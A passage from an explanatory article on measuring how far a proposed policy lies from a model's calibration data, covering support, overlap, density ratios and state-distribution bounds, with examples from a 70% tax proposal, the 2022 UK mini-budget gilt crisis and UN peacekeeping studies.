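# Measuring how far a proposed policy lies from the data a model was calibrated on

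## What it means for a policy to lie outside the data

Governments, hospitals and companies often want to know what a new policy would do before they adopt it. One common method is to build a model of how people behave, tune it until it reproduces past observations, and then run it with the new policy. The model will produce a prediction for any policy, even one unlike anything in those observations. Statisticians, economists and computer scientists have developed several measures of how far a proposed policy lies from the data behind such a model. These measures compare different things, so a policy can be near the data by one measure and far from it by another.

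Suppose economists fit a model of the American economy to years in which the top income tax rate stayed between 35% and 45%, and a legislator asks them how much revenue a top rate of 70% would raise. The model is a *simulator*, which predicts how people and the economy move from one state to the next under given actions. A state describes the economy and its taxpayers, and an action is the tax the government charges. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to each state, in this case the tax schedule. The *policy parameters* are the numbers that specify the policy, such as rates and income thresholds. The *calibration data* are the observations the economists used to fit the simulator, and the *observed policy* is the schedule, or mix of schedules, in force during the years those data cover.

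The *support* of the data is the set of values, or combinations of values, that the process behind the data can produce. *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals* (King and Zeng, 2006) defines a point as off the support if new draws from the same process have zero probability of landing in some neighborhood of it. A rate of 70% is off the support in the example because the laws of those years never imposed it.

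The example resembles a real proposal. The top U.S. income tax rate was between 35% and 39.6% in every year from 1993 to 2018, according to *U.S Individual Income Tax*, a table in FRED, the data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. In January 2019, after Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez floated a 70% rate on income above $10 million, Ricco and Prisinzano (2019) estimated its ten-year revenue in *The Hidden Revenue Cost of a 70% Top Marginal Rate*. They estimated $382 billion if nobody changed their behavior, and $353 billion using a conventional figure for how taxable income responds to tax rates. When they let business owners turn their firms into corporations to escape the new rate, the estimate fell to $248 billion if the firms paid out all their profits each year, and to $164 billion if the firms kept their profits indefinitely.

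### One variable, several variables, and actions given states

Whether 70% is outside the data depends on which years count as data and how many variables the analyst considers together. The *marginal support* of a variable is the set of values it can take when considered alone. In FRED's table, which starts in 1913, the top rate is 70% or more in every year from 1936 to 1980. Adding those years to the calibration data would bring 70% inside the marginal support of the tax rate.

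Adding older years of data would not settle much, because they do not contain the situation that the 2019 proposal would have created. Many American businesses are "pass-through" firms, whose profits are taxed as the owner's personal income, while corporations pay a separate tax, which stood at 21%. Ricco and Prisinzano measured the incentive to switch between the two forms as the total tax rate on corporate profits minus the rate on pass-through profits. For an owner who retained all profits and could not use a special deduction, the gap was −19.8 percentage points under existing law and −52.8 under the proposal. They found that the proposal would open the widest such gap in a series going back to 1954. High personal rates and low corporate rates had each occurred before, but a 70% personal rate had not occurred alongside a 21% corporate rate. The *joint support* is the set of combinations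 of values that can occur, and it is usually much smaller than the separate range of each variable suggests.

Environmental health has the same difficulty. *Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations* (Koo, Stuart and colleagues, 2026) studies pesticide exposure among women in California's Salinas Valley. Five of the seven classes of pesticide had pairwise correlations between 0.70 and 0.88, so women with high exposure to one tended to have high exposure to the others. A hypothetical policy that cuts exposure to only one class can therefore produce mixtures that hardly any woman in the study experienced, even if each exposure level is common on its own.

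The *conditional support* of actions is the set of actions that can occur in a given state. If rates of 45% occurred only in boom years, the data would include 45% rates and recessions, but not a 45% rate in a recession. *Overlap*, or *positivity*, requires a proposed policy to stay within the conditional support. Koo and colleagues' version requires that whenever a state and an observed action can occur together, the same state and the policy's replacement action can also occur together. The conditional support distinguishes an unfamiliar action in a familiar state from a state that is itself new, while the joint support groups the two cases together.

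A richer description of the state makes it more likely that the analyst is comparing similar situations, but it also leaves fewer observations in each state, and so fewer actions to compare. Koo and colleagues note that adding variables can make positivity less likely to hold.

### Gaps that more data would fill and gaps that it would not

A *structural* gap is a region where the process behind the data could never produce observations. A *practical* gap is a region where it could, but observations are few or missing by chance. *Toward New Directions in Human Biology* (2025) calls these gaps "deterministic" and "stochastic". Its example of a deterministic gap is people born without a uterus, who cannot have a hysterectomy, so even a larger sample would not include any who had one.

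Tax law often produces structural gaps because it normally sets one schedule for everybody in a given year. In the example, no taxpayer with an income of $20 million could have faced a 70% rate, and another million tax returns from the same years would not change that. A deep recession under a 45% rate might be a practical gap, because nothing ruled it out and a longer record could include one. In a structural gap, as Koo and colleagues explain, the data do not define the average outcome, whereas in a practical gap they define it but include too few observations to estimate it reliably.

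In a finite sample, both kinds of gap can appear as a region with no observations, so telling them apart usually takes knowledge from outside the sample, such as the text of the law or the rules of the trial. The problem is worse for continuous quantities such as tax rates or doses, because exact values seldom repeat. The analyst has to estimate how densely the observations lie around a value, and *Feasible Dose-Response Curves for Continuous Treatments Under Positivity Violations* (2025) points out that the conclusion then depends on the estimation method.

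Some proposals are certain to run into a structural gap. *Studying continuous, time-varying, and/or complex exposures using longitudinal modified treatment policies* (2023) points out that a policy that shifts everyone's exposure by the same amount pushes anyone already at the end of the observed range outside it. For example, adding five points to each year's top rate would move the years at 45%, the highest rate in the data, to 50%. An analyst can cap the new rate at 45% to stay within the data, but that answers a different question from the one the legislator asked.

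### Parameters, actions and states

An analyst can measure the distance between a proposed policy and the observed one in three places.

The policy's parameters are the easiest to compare. Raising a tax rate from 37% to 70% is a change of 33 points, and the calculation needs only the two schedules and, if several parameters change at once, a common scale for them. Because it uses no data about taxpayers, the result can mislead, since parameters can change without affecting behavior. For example, *Parameter Space Noise for Exploration* (2017) describes a neural network that scores each available action and picks the best. Adding the same constant to every score changes the network's parameters but not its choices.

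To compare actions, the analyst asks what the two policies would do in the same state. This requires knowing both rules, or estimating the observed one from records, and deciding which states count. The 70% proposal would change nothing for the great majority of taxpayers and a great deal for a few, so the change would look tiny averaged over taxpayers and huge averaged over dollars earned above $10 million. *Iteratively Learn Diverse Strategies with State Distance Information* (2023) averages over the states that the two policies actually visit, on the grounds that a policy's actions in states it never reaches can be arbitrary. Wei (2026), in *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness*, uses the difference in the state where the two policies differ most.

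The last way to compare policies is by the states they lead to. The *state distribution* is how often each state occurs under a policy, and in the discounted version later periods count for less. *General Characterization of Agents by States they Visit* (2020) includes a simple baseline that cuts each state variable into ten equal bins, counts how often each policy lands in each bin, and adds up the differences. This comparison can still miss differences between policies. In one small grid world in *Towards A Unified Policy Abstraction Theory and Representation Learning Approach* (2022), the reward depended on a single move in a single square, and visit frequencies did not reveal how the two policies differed.

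Comparing states is also difficult for an untried policy because nobody has observed the states it leads to. The analyst often has to predict them with the simulator, whose reliability is in doubt. If the simulator underestimates how many owners would convert their firms, it will also predict an economy too much like the old one, and the distance will be too small. A large distance is harder to dismiss, because if the simulator predicts states unlike any in its calibration data, either it is right and the policy does lead outside the data, or its predictions are already wrong.

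### Two measures on three states

Suppose an economy has only three states and there are two proposed policies, A and B. The *density ratio* of a state is its probability under a proposed policy divided by its probability in the data.

| Unemployment | Share of periods in the data | Share under A | Density ratio, A | Share under B | Density ratio, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
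| Middling | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| High | 0.1 | 0.4 | 4 | 0.1 | 1 |

The *total variation distance* is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. It runs from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when they do not overlap, and it equals half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities for each outcome. For A that is half of 0.3 + 0 + 0.3, or 0.3, and the event with the largest difference is high unemployment, at 0.4 against 0.1. For B it is half of 0.3 + 0.3 + 0, which is also 0.3.

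The two policies are equally far from the data by this measure, but the density ratios show that A is much harder to evaluate. In a record of 100 quarters, ten had high unemployment, and under A each of those ten has to count as four. Under B, no quarter counts as more than 1.6. Total variation distance doesn't depend on whether the extra probability goes to common states or rare ones. A policy that spent 2% of its time in a state absent from the data could have a total variation distance of only 0.02, but the density ratio for that state would have a zero in the denominator.

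Both measures help the analyst work out how a policy would change average revenue. If revenue is 10, 8 and 3 in the three states, the average in the data is 8.5. Weighting each observation by its density ratio gives the average under policy A, 6.4, without a simulator. The average can move by no more than the total variation distance times the gap between the best and worst outcomes, which for A is 0.3 × 7 = 2.1. Policy A lowers the average by the full 2.1 because it shifts time from the best state to the worst. Policy B raises it by 0.6. These calculations assume that each state yields the same revenue under the new policy as under the old.

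When the actions change as well, the combined ratio is the state ratio times the action ratio. If the observed policy cut taxes in one out of five high-unemployment quarters and A always cuts them, the action ratio is 5. With a state ratio of 4, the combined ratio is 4 × 5 = 20. Wei uses a ratio of this form, with discounting.

### What distance can and cannot show

King and Zeng observe that a statistical model gives no warning when it is applied far from the data. If it implies that one more year of education raises annual income by $1,000, it also implies that fifty more years raise it by $50,000. An analyst can apply the formula anywhere but can check it only near the data. A straight line and a gentle curve may fit the observed range equally well but give different predictions outside it, and King and Zeng prove that the possible difference between such models grows with distance from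 the data. *Model dependence* is the extent to which an answer changes between models that fit the observed data about equally well.

*Laffer Curves Are Flat* (Moore, Pecoraro and Splinter, 2026) uses one model of the American economy with three descriptions of the income that the top tax rate applies to. The first version applies the rate to wages alone, the second applies it to all income, and the third follows actual law and also lets business activity shift into corporations. All three produce similar distributions of income, and all three show zero revenue change at the existing rate of 37% because that is the baseline. But the revenue-maximizing rate is 73% in the first version, 52% in the second and 47% in the third. At a rate of 70%, a further increase would still raise revenue in the first version, but the other two would already be far past the peak.

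A distance measure can indicate that an answer about 70% will rest heavily on choices like these. It cannot show that the answer is wrong, because a simulator with the right equations would be right at 70% too. King and Zeng stress that picking the best-fitting model doesn't help when all the evidence on fit comes from somewhere else. Outside knowledge can help. Moore and colleagues, for example, have a good reason to prefer their third version, because it describes the actual tax code. King and Zeng accept that a researcher who knows the correct form of the model has less need of their checks. In *Empirical versus Theoretical Claims about Extreme Counterfactuals* (2009), they recommend the checks for the usual case, in which the researcher is not certain.

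Turning a distance into a range of possible answers requires an assumption about how fast outcomes can change. Koo and colleagues state this assumption explicitly. If revenue cannot change by more than $2 billion (an invented figure) for each percentage point on the tax rate, and the nearest supported rate is 45%, then revenue at 70% lies within $50 billion of revenue at 45%. In a real application, the analyst has to defend the limit, because data from inside the supported region cannot establish it outside that region. With weaker assumptions, the data may narrow the range very little. Manski (2014), in *Identification of income–leisure preferences and evaluation of income tax policy*, assumes only that people like both income and leisure. The hours a person works under today's tax schedule then sometimes bound the hours they would work under a new one, and sometimes imply nothing about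 them.

A short distance doesn't guarantee an accurate prediction either. Suppose the 45% rate in the calibration data was a surcharge that everyone expected to lapse after a year. Few owners would have paid a lawyer to reorganize their firms over it. Avoiding a permanent 45% rate might well be worth the fee, even though the recorded rate and the recorded state of the economy would be the same as before. This is an example of the Lucas critique, the objection that people change how they respond when the policy changes. Positivity also doesn't rule out that the years with high rates differed from the others in some unrecorded way, or that one taxpayer's response depends on what the rest do. For example, Congress may ignore a handful of firms that become corporations but raise the corporate rate if most firms do.

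## A small model economy: why similar policies can lead to distant states, and different policies to the same states

A policy's parameters determine its actions, and its actions help determine which states follow. Each of these steps is a *map*, a rule that gives an output for every input, and either map can turn a small distance into a large one or shrink a large distance to zero. Invented economies with only a few states show how this happens, because a reader can work out every probability by hand.

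### From parameters to actions

Suppose a government rescues any bank whose capital ratio, its own funds as a share of its assets, is below 8.0%. This ratio is the state, and the threshold is the policy's only parameter. The government then lowers the threshold to 7.9%. If 30 of the country's 100 banks have a ratio of 7.95%, the government would rescue all 30 under the old policy and none under the new one. Changing the parameter by 0.1 percentage points therefore reverses the action for 30% of the banks.

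The old policy may have led banks to cluster just below the threshold, since they have a reason to let their ratios slip to 7.95% if a rescue is worth having. Conversely, if no bank has a ratio between 5% and 8%, the minister could lower the threshold from 8% to 5% without changing how any bank is treated. The difference in actions between two threshold rules is the share of banks whose ratios lie between the thresholds, which an analyst can calculate from the data.

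A small change in the threshold can lead to a distant state because the rule treats banks just above and just below the threshold very differently. If the government instead topped up each bank's capital to the threshold, lowering the threshold from 8.0% to 7.9% would cost no bank more than 0.1% of its assets.

Neural networks often shrink distances. For example, a tiny network might set emergency spending from the unemployment rate using two hidden units, which are intermediate calculations between the input and the output. The first unit computes unemployment minus 5, and the second computes 8 minus unemployment. Each unit outputs zero if its result is negative. The network multiplies the first output by 2 and the second by −1, then adds them to get spending. At 7% unemployment, the units output 2 and 1, so spending is 4 − 1 = 3.

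Six parameters specify this network: (1, −5, 2) for one unit and (−1, 8, −1) for the other. A programmer who lists the units in the opposite order gets (−1, 8, −1, 1, −5, 2) instead of (1, −5, 2, −1, 8, −1). The straight-line distance between the two lists is about 19, nearly as large as if the programmer had reversed every sign. But the order of two terms doesn't affect their sum, so both lists give the same spending at every rate of unemployment.

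Larger networks have far more of these duplicates. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, trained simulated robots using networks with two hidden layers of 64 and 32 units. Reordering the units within each layer gives more than 10¹²⁴ lists of parameters for one policy, provided no two units are identical. Fraschini, Tenedini and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Behavioral Compression*, treat this redundancy as one reason computers need so much trial and error to find good policies. Much of the search tests parameters that produce behavior the computer has already tried.

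The same problem affects learning algorithms, many of which improve a policy in small steps and so need a definition of "small". As Achiam and colleagues explain, the standard method limits the straight-line distance between the old and new parameters. "Trust region" methods instead limit the average difference between the old and new action probabilities in the states that the current policy visits. This removes the distortion in the map from parameters to actions, but it doesn't account for how the actions affect the states.

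### The discounted state distribution

To compare where two policies lead, an analyst can use the discounted state distribution, which condenses a whole path of states into one set of shares. If Pₜ(s) is the probability that the economy is in state s after t periods, the discounted share of that state is

d(s) = (1 − γ) × [P₀(s) + γP₁(s) + γ²P₂(s) + …]

The *discount factor* γ is a number between 0 and 1. Multiplying by 1 − γ makes the weights add up to 1. With γ = 0.99, the starting period has a weight of 0.01, the next has 0.0099, and the period 100 steps after the start has about 0.0037.

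If the economy stops with probability 1 − γ in each period, the discounted share of a state is also the probability that the economy stops in that state. It makes γ/(1 − γ) moves on average before stopping, which is 99 moves when γ = 0.99 and 9 when γ = 0.9.

The analyst chooses γ. If a period is a quarter, the 99 moves at γ = 0.99 take almost 25 years, and the 9 moves at γ = 0.9 take just over two. Two policies whose effects diverge slowly can therefore be close with γ = 0.9 and far apart with γ = 0.99. Some researchers don't discount at all. Fraschini and colleagues, for example, give equal weight to every period of an episode of fixed length.

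### A limit on how far the states can move

A difference in actions can move the state distribution only so far. Let D be the total variation distance between the discounted state distributions of the observed and proposed policies. In each state, let the difference in actions be the total variation distance between the two policies' action probabilities, and let A be the average of that difference over the states that the observed policy visits. Then

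D ≤ γ/(1 − γ) × A

Achiam (2016) derived this inequality in *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* and believed it was new. Achiam and colleagues restated it a year later. Both versions have 2γ/(1 − γ) instead of γ/(1 − γ) because they add up the absolute differences between the state probabilities without halving the sum. Wei proves the version above using little more than the game with the clock.

Let d₁ and d₂ be the discounted state distributions under the observed and proposed policies, and let μ be the distribution of the starting state, which is the same for both. Let K₁ and K₂ be the tables of probabilities of moving from one state to another in one period under the two policies. If the economy's state has distribution d₁, its distribution after one period under the proposed policy is d₁K₂.

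With probability 1 − γ the clock stops at once, and the state has distribution μ. Otherwise the economy makes a move and the game goes on as before. Each discounted distribution therefore satisfies

d = (1 − γ)μ + γdK

Subtracting the equation for d₁ from the one for d₂ removes the common starting term:

d₂ − d₁ = γ(d₂K₂ − d₁K₁)

So D equals γ times the distance between d₂K₂ and d₁K₁. Starting with the observed policy's states and following the proposed policy for one period gives d₁K₂. By the triangle inequality, the distance between d₂K₂ and d₁K₁ is at most the distance from d₂K₂ to d₁K₂ plus the distance from d₁K₂ to d₁K₁.

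The leg from d₂K₂ to d₁K₂ is at most D. Both distributions move forward by the same table, so whatever probability they had in common before the move they still have in common afterwards. The leg from d₁K₂ to d₁K₁ is at most A. Here the starting states are the same, and the policies differ only in what they do next. To the extent that they choose the same action in a state, they give the economy the same chances for the following period. Putting the legs together,

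D ≤ γ(D + A)

and moving γD to the left-hand side and dividing by 1 − γ gives the result. Wei reaches the same point by writing the gap between the distributions as an infinite series.

The factor γ/(1 − γ) is the average number of moves before the clock stops. At each move, the two policies have some chance of sending the economy to different states, and the inequality allows for the worst case, in which the paths never meet again.

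The average A uses only states that occur under the observed policy, so an analyst can estimate it from existing records before anyone tries the proposed policy. Earlier inequalities used the largest difference in any state, and Metelli, Mutti and Restelli (2018), in *Configurable Markov Decision Processes*, explain why an average is better. Suppose two policies differ only in one state, where they never choose the same action, and that state accounts for 0.1% of the observed distribution. The largest difference is 1, which with γ = 0.99 gives a limit of 99. That limit is useless because a total variation distance is never above 1. The average difference is 0.001, which gives a limit of 0.099.

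With γ = 0.99, even the average version stops being informative once the average difference exceeds about 1%, because the limit is then greater than 1. Achiam and colleagues used γ = 0.995 in their robot experiments, which lowers the cutoff to about 0.5%. They judged that a learning algorithm built strictly on their guarantees would take steps too small to be practical, so they allowed larger ones. They note that trust region methods, which take these larger steps, usually improve a policy steadily, so the worst case seems to be uncommon, at least in those simulations.

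### A crisis that never ends

A simple economy with two states, normal and crisis, can produce the worst case. In normal times the government either plays safe or takes a gamble, such as letting banks lend without limit. A gamble causes a permanent crisis starting in the next period. The economy starts in the normal state and the observed policy always plays safe, so the data contain only normal periods. The proposed policy gambles with probability ε in each normal period, so the average difference in actions is exactly ε.

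Let c be the discounted share of crisis under the proposed policy. The equation for d says that the economy can be in crisis when the clock stops only if it has made at least one move, and that before its last move it was either in crisis already or in the normal state with a government that gambled:

c = γ[c + (1 − c)ε]

Solving for c gives c = γε/(1 − γ + γε). Since the share of crisis in the data is zero, c is also the total variation distance between the two state distributions. With γ = 0.99:

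| Chance of a gamble per period (ε) | Discounted share of crisis | Limit from the inequality |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.0098 | 0.0099 |
| 0.001 | 0.090 | 0.099 |
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 9.9 |

At ε = 0.01 the policies agree 99% of the time in normal periods, but the proposed policy puts half of the discounted distribution in a state that the data do not contain. The chance that the crisis has begun passes one half after 69 periods. For very small ε the inequality is almost exact. It becomes looser as ε grows because it adds the risk of entering the crisis in every period, even though an economy already in crisis can't enter it again.

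The density ratio for the crisis state is 0.50 divided by zero, so it is infinite. Reweighting normal periods cannot show how much tax a government collects in a crisis. Any figure from a simulator fitted to those periods would come entirely from the simulator's assumptions.

A shorter horizon reduces the total variation distance, but the density ratio stays infinite. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the share of crisis is only 0.083. The same happens if crises end. Suppose that a crisis has a 25% chance of ending each period, so that it lasts four periods on average. The share of crisis becomes γε/(1 − γ + 0.25γ + γε), which is about 0.037 with γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01. The limit from the inequality stays at 0.99 because it does not depend on how quickly the economy recovers. An analyst with good evidence about recovery can therefore derive a much tighter limit, but that evidence has to come from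 outside these data, which contain no crises.

Small changes in actions are most dangerous when their effects last. If the economy soon returns to its earlier state, each unusual action does limited damage, but during a lasting crisis the chance of damage builds up each period. Small but persistent changes in interest rates raise a similar concern.

If the observed policy had gambled with probability 0.0001 per period, crises would make up about 0.98% of the discounted distribution behind the data, and the density ratio for the crisis state under the proposed policy would be about 51 instead of infinite. Crises would then be possible under the observed policy, but a record of 200 periods would still have a 98% chance of containing no gamble. Estimating density ratios from a real record is a separate problem.

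### Robots that act alike and end up elsewhere

Fraschini and colleagues provide evidence that actions can predict states poorly outside toy examples. For each of three simulated machines, they generated 50,000 random policies, each a neural network with about a thousand parameters, and kept the 5% that seemed most distinctive. They then trained another network to compress each policy into a few numbers and rebuild it. An existing method trained this network to make the rebuilt policies choose the same actions as the originals, while the new method trained it to make them visit the same states as a group.

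The researchers then searched the compressed policies for ones that did well on particular tasks. On the simpler machines, a car in a valley and an arm with two joints, the two methods performed about equally well. On Hopper, a one-legged robot that has to keep its balance, the method based on actions failed, while the one based on states found policies competitive with those from standard learning algorithms. For hopping backward, the state-based method found better policies than any in its training set.

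Fraschini and colleagues attribute the difference to errors that compound from one action to the next. The experiment does not fully isolate that explanation, because the new method also chose its 5% of policies differently. Neither change alone produced a well-organized set of compressed policies on Hopper. Matching states helped only if the training set contained enough unusual policies.

### When the response to an action changes

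The inequality assumes that an action has the same consequences under both policies. Metelli and colleagues extend it to cases where the consequences change too. They had in mind situations in which somebody can adjust the surroundings as well as the behavior, as when a driver changes both driving style and tires, but their formula applies just as well to a population that responds to an old action in a new way. It adds a second average inside the inequality:

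D ≤ γ/(1 − γ) × (A + B)

B is the average total variation distance between the old and new probabilities of the next state, given the current state and action. The average runs over the states and actions that occur under the observed policy.

Suppose a new government acts exactly as the old one did, playing safe in every normal period, but investors trust it less. Their distrust gives each normal period a 1% chance of turning into a permanent crisis. The difference in actions is zero and B is 0.01. With γ = 0.99, the share of crisis is 0.50, the same as when the government itself gambled.

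An analyst who compared only actions would find no distance between this government and the data. Estimating A requires records of what the old government did, but no record of the old government shows how people would respond to the new one. Estimating B requires knowing that response, so B quantifies the Lucas critique.

### Different actions, identical states

The inequality limits how far the state distribution can move when actions differ only slightly, but similar state distributions do not imply similar actions. Wei proves by counterexample that an inequality in the other direction requires further assumptions. If actions have no effect on which state comes next, every policy produces the same state distribution. One policy can then choose an action with probability 1/4 and another can choose it with probability 3/4 in the same state, and the distance between their state distributions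 is still zero.

Suppose the state in a farming model is the season's weather, which is dry one year in five whatever the government does. The observed policy pays farmers compensation in a quarter of dry seasons, and the proposed policy pays it in three quarters of them. The difference in actions in a dry season is 0.5, but each kind of weather is as common as before, so the density ratio for each state is 1. Farmers' average incomes may still change a good deal.

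In this version we can still answer the question from the data, because they include some dry seasons with compensation. To evaluate the proposed policy, we weight each of those seasons by three and each dry season without compensation by one third.

Now suppose the observed policy never paid compensation and the proposed one always pays it in a dry season. The two state distributions are still identical, so a check on states alone finds no difference between the policies. But no farmer in the data received compensation, so the data contain nothing about how farmers spend it or whether they plant riskier crops because they expect it. The density ratio for dry seasons with compensation is infinite.

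Comparing combinations of states and actions avoids this mistake. The total variation distance between the two policies' joint distributions of states and actions is 0.1 in the first version and 0.2 in the second. Wei also gives an upper limit for this distance, 1/(1 − γ) × A. It exceeds the limit for states alone by exactly A because the policies can also act differently once they reach a state.

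Identical state distributions may also mean that the analyst has described the states too coarsely. Compensation does not change the weather, but it probably changes farmers' savings, which affect how they cope with the next drought. If the analyst adds savings to the state description, the two policies will no longer produce the same distribution. Leaving out a variable never increases the total variation distance between two state distributions and often reduces it, so a small distance may only mean that the description omits a variable the policies affect differently.

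### The British budget of September 2022

On 23 September 2022 the British finance minister, Kwasi Kwarteng, announced a package of tax cuts that became known as the "mini-budget". Many of the changes in tax rates were modest. According to *The Growth Plan 2022*, a summary by the law firm CMS, the basic rate of income tax would fall from 20% to 19%, and the 45% rate on incomes above £150,000 would be abolished. The government's press release, *Chancellor announces new Growth Plan with biggest package of tax cuts*, adds that the top rate would then be 40%, that corporation tax would stay at 19% instead of rising, and that the government would reverse a recent increase of 1.25 percentage points in National Insurance, a tax on earnings. Several of these measures kept or restored a recent rate.

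The package was expensive, however. Dunton (2022), in *Bank of England chief calls mini-budget fallout ‘unprecedented’*, puts it at £45 billion of unfunded tax cuts, and Kwarteng called it "the biggest package in generations". The government was also promising to hold down energy bills for households and businesses. An analyst would have found the policy close to the data by comparing each new tax rate with the old one, but much further away by adding up the cost.

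Yields on British government bonds, known as gilts, rose far faster than at any other time since at least 2000. A gilt's yield is the annual return to an investor who buys it at the current price, so yields rise when prices fall. Cunliffe (2022), then the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, gave the figures in a letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee. In the Bank's daily data on 30-year gilts, which went back to 2000, the largest one-day rise before that week was 0.29 percentage points. That week, yields rose by more than 0.35 points on each of two days. The increase over four days was more than twice the previous record, set during the panic at the start of the pandemic in 2020, and more than three times any other four-day rise.

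The moves also exceeded what regulators had planned for. The 30-year yield rose by 1.6 percentage points in a few days. In 2018 the Bank had assessed whether large pension schemes could meet demands for cash if interest rates suddenly rose by up to one point, and Cunliffe writes that other tests had used the same maximum.

Pension schemes were part of the reason. Many of them held gilts through liability-driven investment (LDI) funds, which borrow money to buy more gilts than the schemes' own contributions would pay for. In an example from *What caused the LDI crisis?* (Pinter, Siriwardane and Walker, 2024), a pension scheme with £100 puts £30 into an LDI fund, which borrows £120 and buys £150 of gilts. If gilt prices fall by 20%, the gilts are worth £120, the same as the debt, and the fund has nothing left of its own. A rise of about one percentage point in the yield of a 20-year gilt is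 enough to cause such a fall.

The scheme in the example still has £70 elsewhere, which could rescue the fund. But the scheme's trustees may have to approve moving that money, and the lenders will not wait. The fund has to sell gilts, which pushes prices down further and forces other funds to sell too. As with the bank rescue threshold, a slightly larger fall in prices can force a fund that was holding its gilts to sell them. Cunliffe reports that by the evening of 26 September, warnings from the market implied extra sales of at least £50 billion in a short time, when normal trading in long-term gilts was about £12 billion a day.

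*Fire sales of safe assets* (2024), a more technical study by Pinter, Siriwardane and Walker, estimates how much of the fall in prices came from these forced sales. The budget would have lowered gilt prices even if no fund had sold, so the study compares gilts with very similar maturities at the same hour of the same day. News about the budget should have affected such gilts almost equally, but LDI funds had held more of some than of others at the beginning of September. At the worst point, the gilts that the funds held heavily sold at a discount of 6.87%. The discount had disappeared by the end of October, which suggests that the funds sold because they needed cash, not simply because they knew something about the gilts that other investors had missed.

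Pinter and colleagues use this discount to calculate that forced sales accounted for at least half of the fall in long-term gilt prices, and they say the rest was probably due to the government's fiscal policy. Their estimate for forced sales rests on a careful comparison and what they describe as a back-of-the-envelope calculation. The share they attribute to fiscal policy is whatever remains, so it may include other influences, such as the Bank's plan to start selling some of its own gilts in early October.

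The budget is only partly an example of a small change that leads far from the data, because the changes in rates were mostly small but the amount of money was not. The funds' borrowing greatly enlarged the effect, and a model that described the state by tax rates, growth, inflation and public debt would have had no variable for that borrowing. The funds entered September with about £300 billion in assets, almost twice the money that pension schemes had put in. That ratio rose to 2.8 after the announcement, and the funds sold about £25 billion of gilts over the following weeks.

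The data do not show what would have happened after the budget if the Bank had not intervened. On 28 September the Bank announced that it would buy long-term gilts, and the 30-year yield fell by more than a percentage point that day. Its purchases were small, at £3.7 billion in the first six operations, but the announcement gave the funds time to raise money. Pinter and colleagues note that without the intervention, prices could have fallen further, and forced sales might have accounted for more than half of the fall.

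## UN peacekeeping: convex hulls, Gower distance and Mahalanobis distance

Many policy studies fit a formula to a table of past cases instead of simulating a whole economy. Each row is one case, such as a war or a country in a given year, and each column is a variable. A proposed policy is a new row, and an analyst can measure how far it lies from the existing rows. The political scientists Gary King and Langche Zeng worked out two ways of doing this and tried them on a well-known study of United Nations peacekeeping.

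### Seven operations in 122 civil wars

In *International Peacebuilding* (2000), Michael Doyle and Nicholas Sambanis examined 124 civil wars since the Second World War to see what helped build peace afterwards. They found strong results for "multidimensional" UN operations, which also take on civilian tasks such as rebuilding the economy, reforming institutions and overseeing elections. Their key model predicts the odds of success from 11 variables, including whether the UN ran such an operation, how long the war lasted and whether the parties signed a treaty. The model covers 122 of the wars, only seven of which had a multidimensional operation. With the other variables held constant, such an operation multiplied the odds of success by 23.

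A claim like this depends on how the seven wars with UN involvement would have turned out without it, and how the other 115 would have turned out with it. King and Zeng (2007), in *When Can History Be Our Guide?*, constructed a counterfactual for each war by switching the UN variable and leaving the other ten variables at their actual values.

They also fitted a second model, which adds one term to the original so that the effect of an operation can depend on how long the war lasted. Doyle and Sambanis stress how such factors interact, so their theory gives no reason to leave the term out. The two models fit the actual outcomes almost equally well, scoring 0.423 (original) and 0.433 (new) on a standard measure of fit. The models' predictions differ noticeably for only six wars.

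The two models give very different predictions for the what-if questions. When the original model gives a war a 50% chance of success, the new model's prediction can be almost anything from 0% to 100%. In the original model, UN peacekeeping multiplies the odds of success by 23, whatever the length of the war. The new model's coefficients imply a factor of about 1.6 for a war of five months, 23 for one of six and a half years and 110 for one of ten years. The original model therefore implies that peacekeeping raises the probability of success most in short wars, while the new one implies that it does so most in wars of about ten years and very little in short ones.

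The data do not settle which model is better. The usual test of the extra term gives a p-value of 0.001, which favors including it, but comparing the two models' likelihoods gives about 0.22, which doesn't. This disagreement isn't surprising with only seven operations in the data. Sambanis and Doyle relied on the likelihoods when they defended their study, and King and Zeng, in *Detecting Model Dependence in Statistical Inference*, objected that they had ignored the test of the extra term. But King and Zeng do not prefer the new model either.

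One cause of the trouble is the treaty variable. All seven multidimensional operations followed a signed treaty, but only about 20% of the other wars had one. The data therefore contain no multidimensional operation without a treaty, which is a failure of overlap. To use the roughly 80% of other wars without a treaty as a comparison group, the model has to extrapolate how they would have turned out with one.

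### The hull test

Checking variables one at a time misses new combinations of familiar values. The convex hull is a region defined by all the variables together. With two variables, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around pins on a board, where each pin is an observation. Estimating an outcome at a point inside the hull is *interpolation*, and estimating one at a point outside it is *extrapolation*.

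Statisticians had long defined extrapolation as prediction outside the convex hull of the data, but they rarely checked for it with more than a few variables because the hull becomes too complicated to describe. With n observations and k variables, the hull can have on the order of n^(k/2) faces, which is about 300 billion for 122 wars and 11 variables.

King and Zeng avoid describing the hull at all. Every point in it is a weighted average of the observations, so their program only has to look for the weights. If x is the proposed row and x₁, …, xₙ are the observed rows, it looks for numbers w₁, …, wₙ that satisfy

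w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ = x

w₁ + … + wₙ = 1, with every wᵢ ≥ 0

The first line is a separate equation for each variable, so the peacekeeping data give 12 equations in 122 unknown weights. This is a *linear program*, a standard type of problem in which all the conditions are linear. Solving one normally means finding the best solution, but here any solution shows that the proposal is inside the hull. The calculation takes seconds even with many variables. After distributing their paper, King and Zeng learned that a 1986 note had described a related method. Only one research article had cited the note in almost 20 years.

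None of the 122 peacekeeping counterfactuals was inside the hull.

### Counting nearby observations

The hull test gives only a yes or a no, so King and Zeng add a measure of how much of the data lies near the proposal. The *Gower distance* between two rows takes the gap in each variable as a share of that variable's range and averages these shares:

G = (1/k) × [|gap in variable 1| / range 1 + … + |gap in variable k| / range k]

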